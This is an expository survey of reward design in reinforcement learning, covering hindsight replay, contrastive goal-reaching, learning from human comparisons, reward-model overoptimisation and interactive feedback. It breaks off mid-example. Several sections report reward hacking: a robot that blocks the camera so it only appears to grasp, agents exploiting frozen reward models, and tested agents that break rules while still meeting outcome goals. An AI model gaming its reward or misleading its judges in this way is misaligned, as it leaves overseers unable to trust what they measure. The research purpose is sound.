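Engineers still use success classifiers. For *PAKT* (2026), a robot-training method, a person steered the arm and pressed a button whenever the task was complete, producing about 1,500 pictures of success and 3,000 of failure per task. The failures deliberately included near misses, such as a memory module touching the wrong slot. The classifier stayed fixed during training, so its reliability depended on whether people had thought of the right near misses. Large pretrained models can replace these classifiers, but in *CriticHack* (2026),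 policies trained on such models' scores succeeded more often and also handled wrong objects more often.

### Treating a miss as a success

A classifier gives the agent some guidance before it succeeds, but an agent rewarded only for reaching the target learns nothing if it always misses. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to learn from the misses. Its example is a hockey player whose shot goes past the right side of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

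Suppose an agent on a five-by-five grid starts in the corner square A1 and must reach the opposite corner, E5. It receives 0 for a move that ends on the goal and −1 for any other move. In four moves it gets only as far as C3. Hindsight replay stores the run as it happened, then stores it again as if C3 had been the goal.

| Move | Reward, goal E5 | Reward, goal C3 | Return from here, goal C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
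| A1 to B1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| B1 to B2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| B2 to C2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C2 to C3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Every move looks equally bad under the original goal, but changing the goal to C3 makes the returns reflect each square's distance from it. The agent can also use B1, B2 and C2 as goals for the moves that led to them. The first move then has four possible goals, the second has three, the third has two and the last has one, so four moves yield ten relabelled examples. The later method *GCHR* (2025) still draws its replacement goals from the states reached in the same run.

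Because the policy takes the goal as an input, what it learns about reaching nearby squares can carry over to distant ones. If the agent has reached C3 and D2 by moving right and up, the policy may also choose those moves when the goal is E5. Relabelling is valid because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not how the world responds to them. It requires a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for a different goal.

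In one test, the agent flipped one bit at a time to make a string of bits match a target. A standard algorithm solved this for up to 13 bits, or about 8,000 possible strings. With relabelling, it solved it for 50 bits, or about a quadrillion strings. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to target positions, and the policies then worked on a physical arm. Relabelling did better with the all-or-nothing reward than with a shaped one.

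Lifting was harder. At first the researchers could train the arm only by starting half of the runs from a recorded state in which it already held the box, which is a small piece of demonstration. They later found this unnecessary if some of the target positions were on the table. The difficulty makes sense because the goals were positions of the box. If the arm never touches the box, the only position to relabel with is the box's starting position, and the agent learns only that the box doesn't move when it isn't touched.

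Relabelling also has trouble with distant goals. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that relabelling relies on random exploration to get near the real goal, and that the chance of getting near it falls exponentially with distance.

### Learning which futures follow an action

Hindsight replay still needs a rule for deciding when the agent has reached a goal, such as a maximum distance between the box and its target. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrastive reinforcement learning, which doesn't need such a rule. This method trains a network called a critic to judge whether a given state is likely to follow from a given action.

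The critic has two parts. One turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and the other turns a possible goal into a list of the same length, $\psi(g)$. The score is their inner product:

$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)$$

The critic learns to give high scores to positive pairs and low scores to negative ones. For a positive pair, the algorithm takes a state and action from a recorded run and a later state from the same run. It chooses the gap between the two states at random, with short gaps more likely than long ones. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the average gap is about 100 steps. For a negative pair, it combines the same state and action with a state that came after a randomly chosen point in the data.

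Suppose the two kinds are equally common. The best possible estimate of the probability that a pair is positive is then

$$\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g \mid s,a) + p(g)}$$

where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is how often $g$ turns up after this state and action, and $p(g)$ is how often it turns up in general. The critic's score is the logarithm of the odds, so with perfect training

$$f(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

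If the goal square makes up 1% of later states overall, 4% of those after a move to the right and 0.5% of those after a move to the left, the move to the right scores 1.39 and the move to the left scores −0.69.

The score can replace a value estimate because $p(g \mid s,a)$ is an expected return. It adds up the probabilities of being at the goal at each future step, with later steps discounted, which gives the return an agent would expect if it were rewarded only for being there. Dividing by $p(g)$ does not change how actions rank, since $p(g)$ is the same for all of them. The policy therefore learns to choose actions with high scores for its goal. However, the data come from runs aimed at many different goals, so the critic's estimates reflect what the agent tended to do across all of them, not what it would do if it were always aiming for $g$.

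### One goal and no rewards

Researchers usually gave goal-reaching agents a range of practice goals, from easy to hard. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave the agent one observation of the hard goal and had it aim for that goal in every run, without rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. They expected the agent to do badly because the critic's scores for the goal should be meaningless until the agent has reached it, and nothing in the method explicitly encourages exploration.

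They tried it on three tasks with a simulated robot arm and one maze.

| Task | Random policy | First success with a single goal |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | None in 600,000 runs | After 3,197 runs |
| Move a block to another bin | None in 600,000 runs | After 9,329 runs |
| Insert a peg in a hole | None in 600,000 runs | After 15,895 runs |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | None in 400,000 runs | After 11,724 runs |

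The random policy took 75 million steps in each arm task and 40 million in the maze. The step counts for the first successes are averages over five training runs. Long before its first success, the arm learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid to flip it over. The goal in the block task did not specify how to move the block, and one training run ended with a policy that flicked it into the other bin, while another ended with a policy that lifted it gently.

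The single goal worked better than a range of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. A standard algorithm almost never reached the goal, even with hindsight relabelling or a dense reward. That comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because it involves one algorithm and four tasks chosen to be hard to explore. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison. Its contrastive method, also given one fixed goal, matched or beat an agent with hand-written dense rewards on 12 of 18 tasks and did worse on the other six.

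### Why the agent explores

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach could not explain their result, but they found that the agent explored badly when its critic processed the state, action and goal together in one network, so splitting the critic into $\phi$ and $\psi$ seemed to matter. In October 2025, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. It is based on how similar the network's representation of a state, $\psi(s)$, is to its representation of the goal, $\psi(g)$.

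They assume that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average representation of the states that follow. The score is then

$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\psi(s_f)^{\top}\psi(g)\right]$$

where $s_f$ is a future state. In other words, the agent behaves as if it received a reward for visiting states whose representations resemble the goal's.

At the start of training, the network has not learned to tell states apart, so they all resemble the goal. As the agent visits an area, the critic has to distinguish the states there from one another. Training removes what their representations have in common, because it doesn't help distinguish them and leaves less of a fixed-length representation for features that do. The goal's representation still contains that common part because the agent has never been there. Visited states come to resemble the goal less than unvisited ones do,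 so the agent moves on. After the agent first reaches the goal, the goal appears in positive pairs with the states on the way, which become more similar to it. The agent then follows those states back to the goal.

This behaviour doesn't require a novelty bonus. Bastankhah and colleagues tested the idea on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using a table of representations instead of a neural network. Before the first success, the states the agent visited most were the least similar to the goal, and afterwards they were the most similar. When they stored one similarity number for each pair of states instead of a list of numbers for each state, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

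The researchers also changed the representations directly, giving a patch of floor in a four-room maze the same representation as the goal. The agent often visited the patch, and made detours to it even on runs in which it reached the real goal. This resembles fooling a success classifier, since the agent pursues any state whose representation matches the goal's. Normally the error corrects itself, because visiting a false goal makes its representation less like the real goal's, but here the researchers kept the patch's representation from changing.

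The theory is well supported in these small environments, but the proof that visited states lose their resemblance assumes that the goal's representation does not change. The tests also used mazes and a puzzle, not the robot arm.

### Very deep networks

Reinforcement learning has mostly used small networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025). They relied on fast simulation software from *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024). The software runs 10 million steps of practice in about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

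Networks of up to 64 layers spent two to five times as long near the goal as four-layer networks in robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times as long in some large mazes, and more than 50 times as long in humanoid tasks. The biggest ratios are partly due to the four-layer networks doing so badly. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily.

The humanoid's behaviour also changed with network depth. With four layers, it fell over or threw itself at the target, but with 16 it walked there upright. When a wall stood in the way, the humanoid collapsed with 64 layers, but with 256 it learned to vault over the wall or to sit on it and wriggle across. Training included no recordings or posture terms to encourage upright walking, so a sufficiently capable agent can apparently find a reasonable gait simply because it is a good way to reach the goal. It can learn to vault for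 the same reason, whether or not a designer wants it to.

### What a goal state leaves out

Most goals specify only part of the final state. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the goal is the robot's position in navigation tasks and the object's position in handling tasks. A robot that delivers a cup to the right spot would succeed under such a goal even if it had knocked over a vase. Specifying the whole state would make this a failure, but it would also make harmless differences count as failures, such as a different resting position for the arm.

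When software can inspect the whole state, it can look for side effects separately. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test for AI agents that handle business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. The test checks that the final records are correct and looks for duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones. This works because software can compare a database with its earlier state entry by entry, which is much harder to do with a physical space such as a kitchen.

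Even a perfect comparison of the start and end states misses how the agent got from one to the other. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs achieved every required outcome. In 254 of these 921 runs (28%), the agent broke a rule along the way. It lacked a necessary permission in 164 runs, acted or made a statement without evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88, with some overlap. The share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest. The agents were being tested, not trained, but a reward based only on outcomes would have counted all 254 runs as full successes.

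A goal state also doesn't specify physical safety. A humanoid that throws itself over a wall may reach the goal but break an arm. Bastankhah and colleagues added a restriction by giving every state in one room of the maze a representation opposite to the goal's, and the agent found other routes during both training and testing. Somebody still had to decide which room was dangerous, so the restriction was additional supervision beyond the goal.

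A goal state also doesn't specify what counts as reaching it. In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) distinguish three aims: spending as much time at the goal as possible, being there at an exact moment, and arriving before a deadline. They proved that these aims can require different behaviour. Their example is an agent that can cross a river by a risky jump or a slower bridge. Suppose the jump takes one step and works 8% of the time, a failed jump ends the run, and the bridge takes ten steps but always works. With a deadline of five steps the agent should jump, and with a deadline of twenty it should take the bridge. If the aim is to spend as much time as possible on the other side, and the agent can stay there, the jump is worth 0.08 and the bridge $\gamma^9$, where $\gamma$ is the discount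 factor. The bridge is therefore better when $\gamma$ is 0.9 (0.39) but worse when it is 0.7 (0.04). Contrastive learning aims for time at the goal, whereas the simplest form of hindsight replay, which relabels each run with its last state, is closer to aiming for arrival at an exact moment.

Some tasks, such as balancing or walking until told to stop, have no end state. Fu and colleagues allowed for this by letting the designer ask for an event to happen at every step or at least once. Suppose the estimated probability of "upright" is 0.5 at each of three steps in one run, and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in another. If the estimates are independent, the agent is more likely to be upright at every step in the first run (0.125 against 0.009), but more likely to be upright at least once in the second (0.92 against 0.88).

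Walking is harder to specify with a goal state. A photograph of someone in mid-stride could also show someone falling, and a humanoid about to topple can briefly meet a goal that adds an upright torso and a forward speed of 1 m/s. Requiring both at every time step comes closer to specifying walking, but the designer then has to choose which properties of the body must hold throughout, much as when writing a reward by hand.

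## Human comparisons between behaviours

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people watch pairs of short video clips and choose the better one. A person can usually tell a walk from a fall in a second or two of video, even where a single photograph would be ambiguous. A reward model, a network that predicts a reward from behaviour, learns from people's choices, and the agent trains on its predictions.

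In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the method to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. They argue that comparisons are much easier to provide than demonstrations and don't require a person who can do the task well. They also note that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. Someone who drives fast, for example, may want a self-driving car to be cautious.

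### From a choice to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), made the method work with modern neural networks. Their system repeats five steps:

1. The agent practises, and the program records its behaviour.
2. The program picks two segments, each one to two seconds long, and plays them to a person.
3. The person chooses the better segment or declares a tie. If the person can't compare them, the program discards the pair.
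4. The reward model trains on all the choices so far.
5. The agent trains on the reward model's predictions, and its new behaviour supplies the next pairs.

The steps run side by side, so the agent doesn't have to wait for answers. The reward model gives every step of a segment a number $\hat r$. To connect these numbers to the person's choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It predicts that the person will prefer segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ with probability

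$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 in the first segment and 2 in the second. The formula then gives $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 73%. Any other pair of sums that are one apart gives the same result.

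Training minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

over all the recorded pairs. If the person chose the first segment, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0, and for a tie both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first segment and 1.31 if they chose the second. The unexpected choice also changes the predicted sums almost three times as strongly.

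People compare whole segments, so the reward model has to infer from many pairs which moments were good. If people consistently prefer segments in which the body rotates, whatever else happens in them, the best explanation is that rotation earns reward.

People also press the wrong button sometimes. If the two behaviours' summed predicted rewards are 10 apart, the plain formula gives the less likely choice a probability near zero, and a single slip adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. The predicted probability of the less likely choice then never falls below 5%, and the same slip adds only about 3.

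Comparisons leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, because adding the same number to every step raises the total reward of both behaviours equally. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. The zero point does not affect the best policy if all runs have the same length, but it can if runs end early, just as the size of the bonus for not falling mattered in Yu, Turk and Liu's walking reward.

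"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" first tested learning from human comparisons on tasks that already had a reward, which was hidden from the agent and used only to measure its performance. In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task.

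In one robotics task, human comparisons worked better than comparisons computed from the true reward. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which the four-legged "ant" stood upright, and this guided the agent better than the true reward's bonus for being upright.

### The backflip

The method is most useful when no reward function exists. Christiano and colleagues used it to teach a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips and land upright, without a demonstration or a written reward. One of the researchers made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The comparisons contained about 900 bits of information, roughly as much as 110 characters of plain text.

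For comparison, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same flip. This reward multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a sum of terms that included height and backward movement. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot trained with it also managed a flip, but a much less elegant one. The researchers based this judgement on their own impression of two videos and did not measure elegance.

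The *DeepMimic* humanoid, which had a recording of a backflip to imitate, learned only a small backward hop unless some of its training episodes started in mid-air. Hopper has a much simpler body, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a person can prefer a clumsy half-rotation to a hop long before the agent completes a flip, so comparisons can reward some of the intermediate steps as well as define success.

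People can also use comparisons to train behaviour that an existing reward discourages. In the racing game Enduro, players score by overtaking. An agent trained on about 1,300 comparisons learned to stay level with other cars instead, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

### Fewer questions

People can answer thousands of questions for one game, but not for every new task a robot has to learn. One way to need fewer is to ask only informative ones. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. If three models give the first segment a 95%, 90% and 10% chance of being preferred, either answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. But in some of their tasks this made learning worse than asking about random pairs did, and *Reward learning from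 human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found no improvement from it.

Asking people to compare behaviours early in training is often unhelpful because an untrained agent does nothing worth comparing. Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games that require long exploration. The agents needed human demonstrations to reach parts of the game where comparisons could help.

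*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) has the agent explore before a person compares any clips of its behaviour. The agent is rewarded for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips show a variety of movements.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience, storing all of it and recomputing every reward whenever the reward model changes. If a step earned 0.2 under an earlier model and the latest answers lower its reward to −0.5, the agent learns from −0.5. Christiano and colleagues instead used learning algorithms that discard experience after each update, partly because the reward model keeps changing.

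On three simulated running and walking tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues' version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 answers, fell short of its own algorithm trained on the true reward. Recomputing rewards helped considerably on the four-legged walker, and exploring first helped further.

Besides using a program to answer comparisons, Lee and colleagues judged some behaviours themselves. They used 50 comparisons to teach Hopper a backflip, which had taken about 900 in 2017, and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg. They also trained a two-legged walker on a standard hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to use both legs.

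Later methods let the reward model label some pairs itself, filter out human answers that look like mistakes, or send the agent to places where the reward models disagree. Muslimani and Taylor (2025) used a simpler method in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded 50,000 steps of random behaviour, gave every step the lowest possible reward, and trained the reward model on these steps before asking people for any comparisons. Some random steps are bound to be useful, so a few labels are wrong, but the model starts with a rough estimate of which behaviour is bad. Across nine tasks and four existing methods, this significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 combinations and never significantly harmed it.

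Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, reduce the number of labels needed by pooling them across people. Their users rate single segments as good or bad. An algorithm then groups users with similar tastes and trains one reward model per group. In simulated walking and running tasks with few and noisy labels, the resulting policies worked better for users than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each person. A small number of policies is also easier for a manufacturer to test before release.

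### Simulated judges

Much of the robotics research on preferences replaces the person with a simulated judge, a program that picks whichever segment has the higher true reward. This makes experiments easier to run and repeat. Lee and colleagues used a simulated judge for all their benchmark results, and Ibarz and colleagues used one for most of theirs. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies published between 2012 and 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their method on people other than the authors. Of the studies that did, only 41% included non-experts.

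A simulated judge only works on tasks that already have a written reward, which are the tasks that least need human comparisons. Its answers also always match the score used to evaluate the agent, while people's answers may not. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues' human judges marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not subtract points for dying. Training on simulated answers had worked in this game, but training on the human answers failed, partly because of this difference and partly because the game was very sensitive to labelling mistakes. Training on human answers also gave clearly worse results in Breakout and Pong, similar results in most of the other games, and better results in one.

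Muslimani and Taylor tested their method on 16 people, of whom 7 taught a simulated pendulum to swing up with 40 comparisons each and 12 taught a cart to swing up a pole with 48 each. The head start from random behaviour helped significantly in both tasks, and on the cart it worked about as well with people as with a simulated judge. Muslimani and Taylor chose these tasks, which are among the easiest in the field, because they need so few comparisons.

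### Asking people for more than a choice

Two studies from 2026 had people explain their choices as well as make them. In one, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used a real robot arm. They point out that "which is better?" often has no clear answer. For example, one run may pick up the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Their annotators watched two complete runs side by side and compared them on qualities such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. In the toast task, the annotators named the qualities themselves and made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of runs, using 41 labels.

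The reward model takes the name of a quality as part of its input and scores each run separately on each quality. The policy then learns to reproduce each recorded run when given that run's scores. At test time, the user specifies the scores it should aim for, for example a high score for "orange bowl" and low scores for the other bowls.

| Task | Demonstrations at the start | Pairs compared | Imitating successful runs | One overall preference | Separate qualities |
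|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 100 | 325 | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 148 | 295 | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 138 | 239 | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 0 | 250 | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | | | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The table shows success rates over 20 trials per method and task. The pair counts are for judging separate qualities. For the overall preference, Torne and colleagues collected more pairs until the number of judgements was similar in most tasks, so the advantage of judging separate qualities does not come simply from having more labels. Judging several qualities at once was also about 1.85 times as fast per label, because the annotator watched each pair of videos only once.

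Only the cube task started without demonstrations, and its policy began as π0.5, a general-purpose robot model already trained on recordings. With three bowls to choose from, the other methods did about as well as chance. This is unsurprising because a single overall preference is not enough to predict which bowl the user will want next time.

Keeping the scores separate may matter as much as collecting them. In a simulated task that required putting two objects away in the right order, a policy that used separate scores succeeded 84% of the time, while one that used the same kind of reward model but averaged its scores succeeded 18% of the time. The second policy also used a different training rule, so averaging may not account for the whole difference.

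In the second study, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people chose the better drive in each of 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Nayak and colleagues trained a reward model to predict both the choice and the reasons. They added its output, with a small weight, to a written reward for reaching the goal without a collision. Three annotators then compared the resulting drives without knowing which policy had produced them.

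| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal | Annotators' preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with a smoothness penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with a smoothness penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

These results are for the larger of the two weights tested. Reasons made a big difference to the annotators' ratings, but so did a penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards, which needs no extra work. With the penalty in place, reasons did not improve the ratings further at either weight. Perhaps 350 choices are too few to determine a reward for every step, and any sensible restriction helps. The policy trained on the written reward alone reached the goal 67.5% of the time, so a reward model trained only on choices was no improvement.

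### Fooling the judge and the reward model

An agent trained on human comparisons can exploit the limits of what the person judging it can see, even though it has no written formula to exploit. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judge saw a flat picture and could not tell how far the hand was from the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth visible, which solved this particular problem. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a wider debate about whether agents trained this way may learn to exploit errors in human judgement or even to manipulate the people who judge them.

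An agent can also exploit the reward model without misleading the people who compare behaviours, because the model's predictions are extrapolations for behaviour that no person has compared. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing reward models from successful training runs and training new agents on them from scratch. Although these agents had a trained reward model from the start, they did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model kept learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the actual game score collapsed.

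The exploits didn't persist when people, or the simulated judge, kept answering questions during training. Once an exploit becomes common, it appears in the clips being compared, the judge prefers the other clips, and the exploit stops earning reward. VICE protects its success classifier in much the same way. In a milder case, Christiano and colleagues asked all the questions at the start of training in Pong, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

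Asking annotators for more comparisons can't correct a mistake that they keep making. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, probably because they wanted to encourage it. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movement. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist circled its starting point for a similar reason.

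### Optimising a reward model too hard

Language-model developers often train against a fixed reward model, so they need to know how far they can optimise against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

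The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Here the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance.

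In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, picking the best of about 150 answers gives the highest gold score, 1.0. Picking the best of 22,000 gives 0.75, and picking the best of 24 million gives 0, no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the formula was

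$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than guessing, whatever their size. Going over the same comparisons four times brought no benefit, whereas four times as many new ones helped substantially. Larger language models did not overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues also tried the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

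The gold model's comparisons were consistent and free of mistakes, so human error can't explain the decline. Imperfect learning by the reward model is enough to cause it, even when every comparison is correct. Human judges add further errors, which the gold score can't measure because this experiment defines it as correct. For example, a gold model could not detect that a grasp only looked right.

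Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for the length of answers, which such models easily learn to rely on, did not help and may have made overoptimisation worse.

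The effect of the amount of comparison data is still unclear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Their formulas can predict a developer's gain from using a larger reward model, but not from paying for another 10,000 human judgements.

### Do people add up rewards?

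All these methods share the Bradley–Terry formula's assumption that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. For example, suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches an exit five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the exit, and in another it takes two steps away from it. The rewards in each segment add up to −2, so the formula predicts a 50–50 split, but hardly anyone would call the two segments equally good.

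*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), by W. Bradley Knox and others, proposes that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best the agent could have done. In the example, the best possible return from the start is −5. After two steps towards the exit, the agent can still achieve −2 − 3 = −5, so the regret is 0. After two steps away, it can achieve at most −2 − 7 = −9, so the regret is 4. Replacing the summed reward in the formula with negative regret gives the segment towards the exit a 98% chance of being preferred.

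The regret model predicted real people's choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it produced better behaviour. These tests did not use deep neural networks. Applying the model with them is harder because regret depends on the best achievable return from each state, which is unknown while the reward is still uncertain.

If the regret account is right, most existing systems are fitting the wrong model to people's answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what follows from this. The number such a system learns for each step is then not the reward but the optimal advantage, which is minus the regret of that step. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the advantage is

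$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where $V^*$ is the best return obtainable from a state and $s'$ is the next state. This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. By Ng and colleagues' theorem, it has the same best policy as the true reward. It is also easier to learn from, since a step towards the exit now scores 0 and a step away scores −2. The mistake may therefore do little harm, which would help to explain why the 2017 method works as well as it does.

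This can fail because the zero point is undetermined. Suppose three quarters of the steps in the recorded clips lead away from the exit, so the average advantage is −1.5. Shifting the average to zero adds 1.5 to every step's advantage. The agent then gets 1.5 for a step towards the exit and −0.5 for a step away, so it gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back. If leaving ends the run and there is no time limit, it scores highest by never leaving.

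## Human corrections, takeovers and ratings

People can give feedback while the agent acts, by rating its last move, pushing a robot's arm or taking over the controls, as well as by comparing video clips afterwards. Feedback given during the task ties approval or disapproval to a particular moment, which makes it easier to tell which action mattered. But the person has to keep watching, and anyone who takes over must be able to do at least part of the task.

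### Praise and disapproval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method in which a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the rating for action $a$ in state $s$, and takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

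Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, this agent does not add up future ratings. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when rating it. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), agents that add up ratings like ordinary rewards often find loops that let them collect praise repeatedly, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist did.

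People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and some agents act faster than that. In one of Knox and Stone's tests, a simulated car that had to rock its way up a hill acted about every 0.15 seconds. TAMER spread each rating evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it. If a rating arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

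In the other test, nine people used ratings to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared 66 lines on average, while the earlier learning methods that Knox and Stone list cleared five or fewer. After thousands of games, however, the best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further, so their understanding of the game limited how good it became.

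### What approval means as the agent improves

TAMER assumes that an action deserves about the same rating whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and MacGlashan and colleagues tested this. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Depending on the group, the dog spent the first two rounds crossing the forbidden squares, taking a safe detour or taking the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of the detour +9.8 on average if the dog had crossed the forbidden squares before, and −18.3 if it had taken the detour before.

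MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, reads a rating as the advantage of the action over the agent's current behaviour:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the current policy's expected return from state $s$. The regret model of human comparisons measures an action against the best possible behaviour, whereas COACH measures it against what the agent usually does.

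As an invented example, suppose a robot should come when its owner calls. Running away is worth 0, turning to face the owner 5 and coming 10. An owner who rates by advantage would give these ratings:

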